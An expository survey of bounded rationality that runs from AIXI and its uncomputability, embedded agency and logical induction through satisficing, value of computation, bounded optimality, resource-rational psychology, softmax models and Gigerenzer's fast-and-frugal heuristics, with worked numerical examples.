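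Chess is simpler in this respect, since both players see the whole board. A typical position allows about 30 moves, so one move by each player gives roughly 1,000 continuations, and a game of 40 moves each gives 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰. Claude Shannon published this estimate in 1950. A computer that checked 10¹⁸ games per second would need about 3 × 10⁹⁴ years to check them all. Recognising positions it had already seen would save much of this work, but there are around 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions, and visiting them all at the same speed would still take about a billion times the age of the universe.

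An ideal agent has to act at every instant in the best way its information allows. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian conclude that no such agent exists in any non-trivial environment, because choosing an action takes computation and computation takes time. They contrast a chess program that works out the right move, but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long, with programs that search selectively and estimate the rest. Computers play chess far better than people because they use the second approach.

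### AIXI, an ideal agent with unlimited computing power

Suppose we had unlimited computing power. Playing perfect chess would then be trivial, but Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, points out that driving a car would not be, because nobody has stated the problem precisely enough for a computer to solve. He proposed a mathematical agent called AIXI as a definition of what a solution would be. AIXI acts, receives an observation and a numerical reward, and acts again. Its aim is the highest total reward over its lifetime, and it starts without knowing what sort of environment it is in. In each cycle it does the following:

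1. It considers every computer program that could be its environment, meaning every program that takes in actions and returns observations and rewards.
2. It discards the programs that would not have produced what it has observed so far.
3. It gives each remaining program q a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simpler explanations count for more.
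4. It considers every policy, which is a complete plan for how to respond to whatever happens. For each policy p it adds up the future rewards R(p, q) that each program would give, multiplied by the program's weight.
5. It takes the first action of the policy with the highest sum, and starts again with the new observation.

The quantity that AIXI maximises in step 4 is:

V(p) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × R(p, q)

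This is an expected utility, with reward as the utility and the weights as the probabilities, except that the weights need not add up to 1. Suppose only two programs fit the history, one 10 bits long and the other 13. The shorter one has eight times the weight, so it gets a probability of 8/9 and the longer one 1/9. If the left lever gives a reward of 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, its expected reward is about 0.89. If the right lever gives 0 in the first and 10 in the second, its expected reward is about 1.11. AIXI pulls the right lever, even though that lever has an 8/9 probability of giving no reward.

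Unlimited computing power does not protect AIXI from bad luck. Hutter describes two environments in which the first action leads irreversibly either to "heaven", with a reward of 1 forever, or to "hell", with no reward. The actions have opposite effects in the two environments, so no agent can do well in both. He remarks that we should not blame an agent too heavily for one wrong decision made with too little information.

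AIXI also needs a time limit. Suppose an agent can earn l days of holiday by first working √l days in a row. If it will live for 110 days, it does best to work for 10 and rest for 100. If it will live forever, a longer stretch of work always earns a better holiday, so it never stops working and never collects any reward.

### Why nobody can build AIXI

No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without producing the next observation. Turing proved that no general method can identify those programs in advance. A problem is called limit computable if a computer can keep improving its answer until it settles on the right one, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that AIXI is not even limit computable. One reason is that a computer can keep improving its estimates of two nearly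 equal actions without ever establishing which is better. A version of AIXI that accepts any action within a small margin of the best is limit computable.

Hutter also designed a version called AIXItl that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per cycle. Each program must propose an action and estimate the reward that will follow. Before the first cycle, AIXItl searches every proof up to a chosen length and keeps only the programs proven never to overestimate their reward. It then runs these programs in every cycle and takes the action with the highest estimate.

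By this measure, AIXItl does at least as well as any program that fits its length and time limits and comes with such a proof. If a short and fast enough program could drive a car expertly and justify its estimates, AIXItl would match it. AIXItl needs about 2^l × t steps per cycle. With a length limit of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, it would have to run up to 10³⁰¹ programs before each action. The initial search for proofs would usually take even longer, because proofs tend to be longer than the programs they describe.

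AIXItl's guarantee also has gaps. AIXItl ignores a program that acts well but cannot justify its estimates. It may also switch programs halfway through a task, which can go badly, just as it is hard to take over another player's chess game.

### How the choice of programming language can ruin AIXI

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so AIXI's weights depend on the choice of language, or reference machine. For pure prediction the choice matters little, since changing the machine changes the number of mistakes by at most a constant. Hutter presented AIXI as a theory without adjustable parameters and argued that it was the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. But Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the choice of machine can matter a great deal for AIXI.

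In one example, the reference machine gives a high weight to a world that punishes AIXI for departing from a chosen policy. The policy can be any computable one, such as "always do nothing". As long as AIXI follows it, this world looks exactly like AIXI's ordinary mixture of possible worlds. If AIXI departs from it once, it gets zero reward forever. Suppose rewards are scaled from 0 to 1 and the punishing world has 100 times the weight of the ordinary mixture. Departing from the policy then has an expected reward of at most 1/101, or about 0.0099. If doing nothing has an expected reward above 0.01, AIXI does nothing. It never finds out whether the punishment is real, because following the policy produces the same observations either way, so the weights never change.

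Leike and Hutter also examined an intelligence score that Hutter had devised with Shane Legg, which averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, weighted in the same way as AIXI's beliefs. Depending on the machine used to define the score, AIXI can score near the bottom and any computable policy can score near the top. Some of the machines in these proofs are contrived, but nobody has found a principled way to pick out the natural ones, and without such a method it is hard to call AIXI unbiased. Adding deliberate exploration would reduce the problem, but the agent would then sometimes choose an action that it had calculated to be worse.

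### Agents inside the world they model

AIXI computes outside its environment and exchanges only actions, observations and rewards with it. A real computer is part of its environment, so it can overheat, lose power or have its hardware modified by someone else. In 2019 the researchers Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant called the resulting problems embedded agency.

One problem is that a computer is smaller than the world that contains it. A computer with n bits of memory can be in 2ⁿ different states, but a world that contains it and anything else can be in more. The computer therefore cannot have a separate internal state for every state of the world, so its model has to leave things out. AIXI, by contrast, can represent every possible environment in full detail.

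Another problem is reasoning about oneself. Suppose a program chooses between a 5-euro note and a 10-euro note by looking for proofs of what it would get in each case. In standard logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. If the program takes the 5, then "if I take the 10, I get nothing" is true. Demski and Garrabrant describe how a program that knows its own code can prove this statement and take the 5 because of it. An agent needs another way to consider what would happen if it did something it is not going to do.

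Other agents pose a similar problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI considers only environments that a program could produce. AIXI itself is not computable, so it never considers an environment that contains another AIXI. If two AIXIs met, each would be wrongly certain that the other did not exist.

### Standards that a computer can meet

Several researchers have looked for an achievable standard to replace logical omniscience. Garrabrant and four colleagues proposed one, called logical induction, in 2016. It applies to a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements while a slower process works through their proofs. Levine explains the idea as a market. Each statement is like a share that pays 1 euro if the statement turns out to be true, and the program's probability is the price. The program meets the standard if no trader with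 a reasonably fast strategy and limited possible losses can make unlimited profits at those prices.

Suppose the program kept pricing shares in statements of the form "this distant digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents. A trader could sell these shares repeatedly and would pay out on only about one in ten. If no fast method can predict the digits, the program has to move its prices towards 10 cents to meet the standard. It can therefore be reasonably uncertain about the digit in Savage's bet before computing it. A computable program can avoid being exploited because logical induction considers only traders with limited computing power, whereas ordinary Dutch books allow any bookmaker.

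Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer extended this approach from beliefs to decisions in 2023 with their theory of bounded inductive rationality. Their agent faces a long series of decisions and considers hypotheses that each specify an action and predict its reward. It has to keep testing every hypothesis that a computer can evaluate efficiently, and follow the ones whose predictions hold up. Suppose it can repeatedly choose between 15 cents and a ticket that pays 1 euro if a distant digit of π is a 7. A hypothesis that predicts 50 cents from the ticket will soon fail its tests, and the agent will learn to take the 15 cents. The same method helps with the two banknotes, because the agent tries taking the 10 and sees what happens.

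Both standards are much weaker than the ideal. They describe only long-run behavior, so an agent that meets them can still make any particular decision badly. The known method for logical induction is also far too slow for practical use. Repeated testing requires that the agent can recover from its mistakes, which is not true in Hutter's example of heaven and hell, where nothing the agent does after its first wrong action makes a difference.

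### Using an ideal that no machine can reach

An unreachable ideal can still be a useful standard for measuring real programs, especially in parts of a problem that are small enough to solve. Computers have worked out the result of perfect play from every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, so researchers can count how often a program makes a mistake in those positions. For larger problems, they can sometimes calculate a limit on how well any agent could do and compare real programs with that limit. A program's shortfall from the ideal can be measured even though philosophers disagree about whether it is always a fault.

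An ideal can also describe what a program would approach with more and more computing power. *On the Computability of AIXI* proposes that any ideal of a perfect agent should at least be limit computable, since otherwise finite computation cannot approximate it. The near-optimal version of AIXI is limit computable. Programmers have built rough approximations to AIXI, one of which learned on its own to play a simplified Pac-Man.

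A design close to the ideal can still perform badly. Hutter considered a simpler time-limited version of AIXI that, given enough extra time, would play chess better than any program that searches every continuation by brute force. He called it practically useless, because brute-force programs play very badly in a reasonable amount of time. Russell and Subramanian doubt that designers should start with a program that would be ideal with unlimited time and then try to speed it up. They recommend looking for the best program that a given machine can run in a given environment, a standard called bounded optimality.

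## How should an agent with limited resources decide?

An agent with limited resources has to decide how much to think as well as what to do. Thinking usually improves a choice, but it takes time, and a good choice can come too late. In an example from an essay on the website Edge, deciding to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car is not very useful if it takes more than a few seconds. Researchers have proposed several formal ways to balance the quality of a choice against the resources spent reaching it. These differ mainly in whether they optimise the point at which a search stops, the next step of thinking, the whole program, or the probability of picking each option.

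### Satisficing: when to stop looking

A satisficer takes the first option that meets a set standard, which Simon called an aspiration level. To see how high the standard should be, suppose someone is selling a bicycle. Each offer is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 euros, and each costs 2 euros in advertising to attract.

If the best offer so far is R, the next one will beat it with probability (100−R)/100, and by (100−R)/2 euros on average. The expected gain from one more offer is the product of the two, (100−R)²/200. The seller should keep looking while this is more than 2 euros and stop when it is less, so the best standard solves:

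(100−R)²/200 = 2

This gives (100−R)² = 400, so R is 80. One offer in five reaches 80 euros, so the seller needs five offers on average and spends 10 euros on advertising. Acceptable offers average 90 euros, which leaves a net gain of 80. The net gain equals the standard because, at the best standard, the seller is indifferent between accepting an offer of exactly R and continuing to search.

Satisficing with a standard of 80 is the best possible policy here, so an ideal agent that had to pay for offers would also use it. A real seller may not be able to compute R, because that requires knowing how offers are distributed. The table gives the results of guessing.

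| Standard | Average number of offers | Average price accepted | Average net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (take the first offer) | 1 | 50 | 48 |
| 60 | 2.5 | 80 | 75 |
| 80 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| 90 | 10 | 95 | 75 |
| 95 | 20 | 97.5 | 57.5 |
| 99 | 100 | 99.5 | −100.5 |

Any standard between 60 and 90 earns the seller at most 5 euros less than the optimum, so a rough guess is often enough. Setting the standard far too high is much worse than setting it far too low. Sellers who know little about the market can protect themselves by adjusting as they go, which Simon also suggested. If they start at 99 and lower the standard after every few refusals, they avoid the loss in the last row without computing R. The economist Reinhard Selten later extended this idea to people with several goals that they cannot combine on one scale. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in his model each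 goal has its own aspiration level, which moves up or down depending on what proves feasible.

Having several standards at once creates new problems, though. In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, David Thorstad (2022) describes a traveller who will book the first hotel room that costs less than 150 dollars, is within five miles of a conference, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. She turns down an excellent room for 100 dollars because it is six miles away, then books a barely satisfactory one at the top of her price range. Under her rule, a price of 149 dollars is as good as a price of 1 dollar. A lower price cannot make up for an extra mile, and anything she forgot to list, such as a rewards programme, is ignored.

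The case for satisficing also depends on search having a cost. The philosopher Michael Slote imagined someone who sells a house for a satisfactory price even though a higher one is available with no delay, effort or risk. Slote thought this could be reasonable, but Thorstad replied that the seller is turning down free money, which they could at least give to charity. The formula supports Thorstad's view, because if each offer for the bicycle cost nothing, the best standard would be 100.

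### The value of a computation

The bicycle seller pays for offers, but an agent's own thinking also uses resources. A chess program, for example, uses clock time on every position it examines. Deciding how much to think, and about what, is called metareasoning. In 1968 James Matheson and the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed choosing computations by how much they are expected to improve the decision. Good wanted to use this to control search in chess, and later gave the name "type II rationality" to maximising expected utility while accounting for the resources deliberation uses. In the 1980s Eric Horvitz, and Stuart Russell with Eric Wefald, developed the idea for AI programs. Russell and Wefald used it to guide a program that played the board game Othello.

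The value of a computation is how much it is expected to improve the agent's choice, minus the loss from the resources it uses and the delay it causes. The definition in *Learning to select computations* (2017) also counts any further thinking that the first computation leads to. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop computing and act.

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with three options. Option A has a utility of 1.5 or −1.5, and option B has a utility of 1.75 or 0.25, with even chances in both cases. The agent already knows the utility of C and can check the utility of A or B, but each check subtracts 0.2 from the agent's utility. Suppose C is worth 0 and there is time for only one check. Without checking, the agent would choose B, which is worth 1 on average.

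- **Checking A** has an even chance of revealing 1.5, in which case the agent switches from B and gains 0.5. The expected improvement is 0.25, so the check has a value of 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05.
- **Checking B** cannot change the choice, because even 0.25 is better than the alternatives. Its value is −0.2.

Now suppose C is worth 1. If a check reveals that B is worth only 0.25, the agent can switch to C and gain 0.75. The expected improvement from checking B is now 0.375 and its value is 0.175, while checking A is still worth 0.05. Raising the value of C has changed which of the other options is worth checking, even though C provides no information about them. An agent therefore cannot choose what to investigate by scoring each option in isolation.

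Calculating the full value of a computation is hard, because the agent has to anticipate everything it might compute next. A common shortcut is to assume that each computation will be the last. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever an agent using this shortcut would keep computing, an optimal agent would too, but the shortcut often makes the agent stop too early. For example, suppose a program can take a guaranteed reward of 0.7 or try an action that earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The action's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The program can simulate the action before choosing, but each simulation reduces its final reward by 0.001.

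One successful simulation would raise the estimated success rate from 1/2 to 2/3, which is still below 0.7. A single simulation therefore cannot change the choice, so an agent using the shortcut runs none. But two successes in a row, which have a probability of 1/3, would raise the estimate to 3/4. Running a second simulation only if the first succeeds therefore improves the expected reward by 0.05/3, or about 0.017, before subtracting an average of only 0.0015 for the simulations.

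By their theorem, the best policy runs at most 207 simulations in this problem. More generally, the average amount that an optimal policy spends on thinking is never more than perfect information would be worth, though it can spend more than that in a particular case. If the evidence keeps returning to an even balance, each new simulation may be as worthwhile as the first. The program will then eventually stop with probability 1, but there is no upper limit on the number of steps it may take.

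These results also matter for programs that play games. Many Go programs simulate random continuations of the game and choose which moves to simulate with methods designed for slot machines, where a bad trial loses real money. A simulated loss does no more harm than a simulated win, so these methods simulate weak-looking moves too rarely. They also have no rule for when to stop. Hay and colleagues designed rules based on the value of computation, which did better than the slot-machine methods in single decisions and in Go. Deciding when to stop is a similar problem for a language model that reasons before answering.

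Metareasoning also takes time and computation. Russell and Subramanian point out that choosing the best computations is often harder than the original decision. A chess program that spent its whole turn working out which positions to examine would have no time left to examine them.

### Bounded optimality: finding the best program

The standard that Russell and Subramanian recommend applies to the whole program, not to each action or series of computations. Let M be a machine, L(M) the set of all programs it can run, and E the environment it will work in. Let V(l, M, E) be the expected utility of what happens when M runs program l in E. A program l* is bounded-optimal if:

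V(l*, M, E) ≥ V(l, M, E) for every program l in L(M)

The utility in this definition belongs to whoever designs or judges the agent. The program does not need to represent it, calculate it or reason at all.

A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any of 2 to the power of 67,108,864 different programs. Most of them do not play legal chess, but because the set is finite, at least one has the best expected results against grandmasters under tournament rules. Any such program is bounded-optimal for that machine and task. This argument does not show how to find one, and Russell and Subramanian had not identified one.

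The optimum can be found for simpler machines that have a few fixed decision procedures and only need to choose which ones to run. For example, three procedures might need 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce decisions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the agent knows it has 8 seconds, it should run the slowest procedure alone. If it is equally likely to be interrupted at any moment in the next 10 seconds, the slowest procedure has only a 30 per cent chance of finishing and an expected value of 0.21. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one has an expected value of 0.25, because the agent can use the first answer if it is interrupted before the second is ready. No other sequence does better.

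Their main example was an automated mail sorter. A camera scans the postcode on each letter, a neural network tries to read it, and the machine sends the letter to a bin. If the next letter arrives before any network has finished, the current letter goes to a reject bin. In their simulation, letters arrived at irregular intervals. A network that ran for 1 second read about 59 per cent of postcodes correctly, and one that ran for 5 seconds read about 99 per cent. The researchers compared the best single network out of 40 with the best sequence of networks, in which quick ones ran first and slower ones improved on their answers if there was time.

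Both arrangements worked best at about six letters a minute, where the sequence of networks achieved about 7 per cent more utility per second than the single network on the same hardware. The sequence's advantage grew as arrival times became less regular, because it can use whatever time it gets, while a single network has to be either fast enough for short gaps or accurate enough for long ones.

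### Why it matters that the optimum is over programs

One of the programs a machine can run is always the best, so bounded optimality is achievable by definition. It also separates the quality of a program from the quality of each action. The bounded-optimal mail sorter will sometimes send a letter to the wrong bin when a slower network would have read the postcode correctly. That error doesn't show that the program is bad, because any change that prevented it might cause more errors elsewhere. A critic would have to identify another program that runs on the same machine and does better overall on the letters it is likely to receive.

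The change also lets optimisation happen before the machine has to decide. A designer can spend months finding a good program, which the machine can then use for millions of decisions. Suppose it costs 100 euros to work out that the best standard for selling bicycles is 80. Someone selling one bicycle should keep their rough guess of 60, because the improvement is worth only 5 euros per bicycle. A shop that will sell more than 20 should pay for the calculation.

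Limits on programs can change what counts as a sensible strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. If ideal players know how many rounds they will play, betrayal in every round is the only equilibrium. In 1985 Abraham Neyman found that a largely cooperative equilibrium, which is better for both players, exists if each player is a simple machine without too many internal states.

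The best program under this definition depends on the exact details of the machine and the environment, so a slightly faster chip might require a completely different program. To avoid this, Russell and Subramanian proposed a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets this standard if there is some fixed number k such that, in every sufficiently complex environment, the program running on a machine k times faster does at least as well in the worst case as any other program on the original machine. Such a program may be inefficient, but only by a constant factor that faster hardware can make up for.

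This version allows general results. Suppose a designer knows good programs for every fixed deadline but not what the deadline will be. The agent can run the program for a 1-second deadline, then those for 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on. On a machine four times faster, this sequence always has an answer at least as good as the one the program made for the actual deadline would have given on the original machine. One factor of two makes up for the time spent on earlier programs, and the other for deadlines that fall between powers of two.

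Designers still need to know what the agent will encounter and how to value the results. If its procedures are learned from examples, errors in estimating their quality reduce performance, although Russell and Subramanian prove a limit on this loss for their simple machines. They think strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve for more complicated machines, and that the best designs may be hard to understand.

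### Resource-rational analysis of human thought

Psychologists have applied the same idea to people. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose explaining human thought as the best use of a brain's limited resources. For a particular kind of decision, the resource-rational method h is the one that maximises:

expected utility of the result of h − expected cost of the time and mental resources that h uses

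The maximum covers only methods that a human brain can carry out. The time and attention a method takes count against it because the person could have used them for something else, so a method can be a poor choice even if it has no other drawback.

To use this as a research method, psychologists first describe the problem that some part of the mind solves. They then make assumptions about which mental operations are available and how much time and computation each one takes, and work out the best method under those assumptions. Finally, they compare its predictions with what people do, and revise the description of the problem or the assumptions if the two differ. Lieder and Griffiths argue that this defines bounded rationality more precisely than a list of biases does, because it predicts which mistakes people should make and when.

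Limited resources may help to explain probability matching. If one button pays out 70 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent, people often press the first about 70 per cent of the time, although pressing it every time would earn more. In 2014 Edward Vul and colleagues explained this by asking how many mental simulations a person should run before each choice. Someone who imagines a single outcome and picks whichever button would have paid chooses the better button 70 per cent of the time, and is paid on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent of trials. Someone who imagines three outcomes and follows the majority chooses it about 78 per cent of the time and is paid on about 61 per cent. If the time and effort of each extra simulation are worth more than about 1.7 per cent of a payout, it is better to run only one.

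Satisficing fits the framework too. In 2011 Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin showed that satisficing with an adjustable standard is the best strategy for some problems in which gathering information takes time or effort. Other studies have found that people fall short of the resource-rational optimum. In one task, people judge whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right, and earn points for each correct answer. Researchers can compute how much evidence they should collect before answering. People tend to collect too much, so they earn fewer points per second than they could.

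Researchers have no agreed way to measure the costs of mental operations. This is a serious problem because almost any behaviour is optimal under some set of costs, so a researcher whose model does not fit can change the assumed costs until it does. The dot experiments have less of this problem because the experimenters set the rewards and can measure the time. Lieder and Griffiths present resource rationality as a tool for finding hypotheses, and think it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. The framework is more convincing when researchers measure a limit in one task and use it to predict errors in another.

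### Paying for information: the softmax rule

The methods so far charge for time or for individual steps of thought. Another approach charges an agent for how far its behaviour departs from what it would do by default. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, start from a default policy p₀(x), the probability that the agent picks option x without thinking about it. After thinking, it picks x with probability p(x). The agent does best by choosing the probabilities p that maximise:

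Σ p(x) × U(x) − (1/β) × Σ p(x) × ln(p(x)/p₀(x))

The first sum is expected utility. The second measures the information needed to move from the default policy to the new one, and is zero if the two policies are the same. The penalty per unit of information is 1/β, so a high β means a small penalty.

Ortega and Braun derive the logarithm from three assumptions: the resources needed to narrow down the possibilities depend only on their probabilities, less probable results take more resources to reach, and the resources used in successive steps add up. Only a logarithm satisfies all three, which imply, for example, that going from eight equally likely options to one takes the same resources as halving the options three times.

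The policy that maximises the formula is:

p(x) = p₀(x) × e^(β × U(x)) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the default gives every option the same probability, this is the softmax rule, which economists know as the multinomial logit model. Better options are more likely, but the agent sometimes picks a worse one.

We can derive the rule for two options with utilities of 1 and 0, an even default and β = 2. If p is the probability of picking the better option, the agent maximises:

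p − ½ × [p × ln(2p) + (1−p) × ln(2(1−p))]

At the maximum the slope is zero, so 1 − ½ × ln(p/(1−p)) = 0. The odds p/(1−p) are then e², or about 7.4 to 1, so the agent picks the better option 88 per cent of the time. Its net utility, after subtracting the information penalty, is about 0.72. Sticking with the default would give 0.50, and always picking the better option would give about 0.65, because the final increase in reliability adds less utility than it adds to the penalty.

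If β is zero, the agent follows its default. As β rises, it gets closer to an ideal agent, and at β = 5 it picks the better option more than 99 per cent of the time. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) describes such agents as points on a curve, each with the best possible trade-off between utility and uncertainty about which option it will pick. The default also matters. If the agent in the example picked the better option only 10 per cent of the time by default, a β of 2 would raise this to about 45 per cent, so it would still choose the worse one more often than not.

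An agent can follow this rule approximately without calculating it. Ortega and Braun imagine someone drawing numbered balls from an urn, putting each one back, and keeping track of the highest number so far. More draws make a high number more likely, but each further draw helps less. In one of their examples, the balls have values from 1 to 10, values around 5 are the most common, and each draw subtracts 0.02 from the final score. The best policy is to stop after about 35 draws. Ortega and Braun prove that taking the best of many draws closely approximates a softmax rule, with the number of draws acting as β.

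Economists arrived at a similar rule by studying attention. In 2003 Christopher Sims proposed the theory of rational inattention, in which people have a limited capacity to take in information and use that capacity as well as they can. The theory can explain why consumers may keep spending as usual while their bank balance falls, even though checking the balance is free. Matějka and McKay (2011), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, applied it to choices between separate options. If the options look equally good before the agent investigates them, its best policy is the plain softmax rule. Otherwise, its prior knowledge makes it more likely to choose some options from the start. These initial leanings are similar to Ortega and Braun's default, except that the agent works out the best default from its prior beliefs.

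Prior knowledge also helps answer a well-known objection to the plain softmax rule. Suppose a commuter is indifferent between a car and a red bus, and takes each half the time. If the city adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour, softmax with an even default gives each option a probability of one third, so the commuter drives less often only because the buses come in two colours. A default that gives the car one half and each bus one quarter keeps the probability of driving at one half.

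Under rational inattention, adding an option can also make an existing one more popular, which cannot happen under the plain softmax rule. Suppose a diner can have a familiar lunch worth 5, or try a café that is worth 8 if its good chef is working and 0 otherwise, with an even chance of each. Phoning to find out costs 2. If the diner phones, lunch is worth 6.5 on average, or 4.5 after the cost, so the diner does not phone and has the familiar lunch. Then a second café opens and employs the same chef on the days when the first does not. Phoning now guarantees a lunch worth 8, or 6 after the cost, so the diner phones and goes to the first café half the time instead of never.

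The main limitation of these models is that they penalize the information an agent uses but not the computation needed to obtain it. Finding out which of two options is better carries the same penalty whether it takes one addition or a thousand years of calculation, as long as the probabilities change by the same amount. Ortega and Braun left to later research the question of how this penalty relates to the time and memory that computer scientists measure. The models are therefore more useful for describing how reliable a limited agent will be than for choosing an algorithm.

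### Deciding how to decide

All of these methods face an objection known as the regress problem. Someone deciding how much to save for retirement can first decide how carefully to think about it. That choice also takes effort, so they could first decide how to make it, and so on. If they have to settle each question before the one below it, they never decide how much to save. It is also odd to tell an agent that is too limited to find the best action to find the best action after allowing for the time and effort of finding it, since this is usually a harder problem.

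The philosopher Jon Elster suggested that the agent should stop at some level and satisfice. Thorstad objects that satisficing also requires decisions. The bicycle seller has to choose a standard and a rule for changing it, and the traveller has to choose an order in which to look at hotels. People often think about such questions, so satisficing alone does not end the regress.

Economists have tried to solve the whole series of problems at once. In 1991 Barton Lipman proved that, if we keep adding levels, the series eventually settles on a single problem that includes every way of thinking about it, and the agent should take the best option in that problem. Reaching it may require continuing past infinitely many levels, which makes this a strange model of an agent with little time to think. Philippe Mongin looked for cases in which the higher levels all lead to the same action, and found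 a solution only when the agent's method of deliberation returns the same action whatever the facts are. Such a method ignores evidence, so it is rarely sensible.

Another reply is that the agent does not have to solve these problems. In Ortega and Braun's model, the agent searches at random until its resources run out. It does not reason about its limits, and only an outside observer describes the result as a trade-off. Lieder and Griffiths argue that people already have good methods for most decisions from evolution, childhood development and learning, so they can use a simple rule without first proving that it is worth using. For artificial agents, Russell and Subramanian have the designer solve the problem instead.

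This explains how a limited agent can act well without an endless series of preliminary decisions. But finding a good method still takes time and effort. Designers have limited time too, and have to decide when to stop improving a program. Evolution and learning can only fit people to conditions that they or their ancestors have met, so an inherited method may work poorly in a new environment. The reply works best when the effort of finding a method is spread over many similar decisions, as with the mail sorter, and less well for a decision that an agent will make only once.

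Thorstad proposes judging each level separately, with no need for one answer that settles them all. Whether an action is rational depends on how it compares with the other available actions, and whether a way of thinking is rational depends on how it compares with other ways of thinking, including the time and effort they take. At most higher levels, it is rational to do nothing, because thinking about how to think about thinking is almost never worth the effort. Many levels may not arise at all, since people cannot deliberately control their thinking beyond the first few.

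He illustrates this with a puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Their method does not suit this problem, but their habit of trusting quick answers may still be rational, because checking every answer would take more effort than avoiding the occasional mistake is worth.

Simon, by contrast, held that behaviour is procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. On his account, if the traveller's rule for choosing hotels was sensible, her booking was rational too. Thorstad would say that her method was rational but her booking was not, because a better room was available. Thorstad's view makes it easier to explain why she would probably change the booking if someone told her about the better room, even if she intended to use the same rule on her next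 trip.

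## Are rules of thumb only second best?

The traveller's rule for choosing a hotel is a heuristic, or rule of thumb, which is a simple procedure that ignores some of the available information. People usually defend heuristics by saying that they save enough time and effort to make up for a slightly worse answer. On that view, someone who already had all the information and unlimited time would have no reason to use one. Since the 1990s the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues have argued that heuristics can also be more accurate than methods that use more information, even when the extra information is already available.

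### Take-the-best and tallying

In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) studied questions such as whether Hamburg or Cologne has more inhabitants. Someone who does not know the answer can use cues, which are facts that tend to go with size. A cue's validity is how often it points to the right city when it distinguishes them. For example, if only one of two large German cities has a football team in the top division, that city is the larger one in 87 per cent of cases.

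Take-the-best uses one cue at a time:

1. If you recognise only one of the cities, choose it. If you recognise neither, guess.
2. If you recognise both, check the cue with the highest validity.
3. If the cue favours one city, choose that city and stop.
4. If it does not, check the next cue. If no cue favours either city, guess.

Tallying ignores the order of the cues. It counts how many favourable features each city has and chooses the city with more.

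Suppose someone recognises cities A and B. Neither is the national capital or a former exposition site, the two cues with the highest validity. Only A has a top football team, and only B has an Intercity train station (validity 78 per cent) and a university (71 per cent). Take-the-best chooses A because of the football team and never considers trains or universities. Tallying gives A one point and B two, so it chooses B.

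The better choice depends on how the cues are related. The football team favours A by odds of 0.87/0.13, or 6.7 to 1. If the cues are independent, the station and the university together favour B by 3.5 × 2.4, or about 8.7 to 1, so B has a 56 per cent chance of being larger. But if the university adds nothing to what the station indicates, the odds favouring B are only 3.5 to 1, and A has a 65 per cent chance of being larger. For independent cues, Konstantinos Katsikopoulos and Laura Martignon proved in 2006 that take-the-best is optimal if each cue's odds are greater than the product of the odds of all the cues after it. The condition fails here because 6.7 is less than 8.7.

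The recognition step can make ignorance useful. In a pilot study, when students in Chicago recognised only one of two German cities, that city was the larger one about 80 per cent of the time. Someone who recognises half the cities and knows nothing else about them can use recognition in about half of all pairs and has to guess in the rest. They will be right 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 50 = 65 per cent of the time. Someone who recognises every city but knows nothing else always has to guess, and will be right only 50 per cent of the time.

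### Contests against regression and machine learning

Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested these rules on all 3,403 pairs of the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. They simulated people with different amounts of knowledge and compared the rules with multiple regression, a statistical method that weights each cue so that the weighted total fits the known cases as closely as possible. On average, take-the-best was right 65.8 per cent of the time, regression 65.7 per cent and tallying 65.6 per cent. Take-the-best looked up an average of 5.9 of the 20 possible pieces of information per pair.

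This was effectively a tie, although regression had the advantage of using the true populations to set its weights. Two other methods scored only about 62 per cent, because they sometimes chose an unrecognised city over a recognised one. When the researchers added the recognition step to these methods, the gap disappeared. Much of the result therefore depended on recognition, which was a very useful cue.

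Cases that a method has not seen are harder to predict. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared the methods on 20 data sets, with questions such as which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. Each method learned from half of the data and was tested on the other half. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) reports that regression fitted the first half best, but both heuristics predicted the second half better on average. Take-the-best used 2.4 cues per question, while regression and the other heuristic used 7.7. Experienced decision theorists whom the researchers asked to guess the result typically expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

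In 2003 Nick Chater and colleagues tested take-the-best against stronger methods, including a neural network. Take-the-best matched or beat them when the methods learned from up to 40 per cent of the cities, but did worse when they learned from more. However, the test included cities the methods had already learned from, which rewards memorisation. Henry Brighton repeated the comparison in 2006 using only unseen cities, and take-the-best did best at every sample size. Supporters of take-the-best ran most of these comparisons. The city data also had only 83 cases, so the results are weak evidence about systems that learn from millions of examples.

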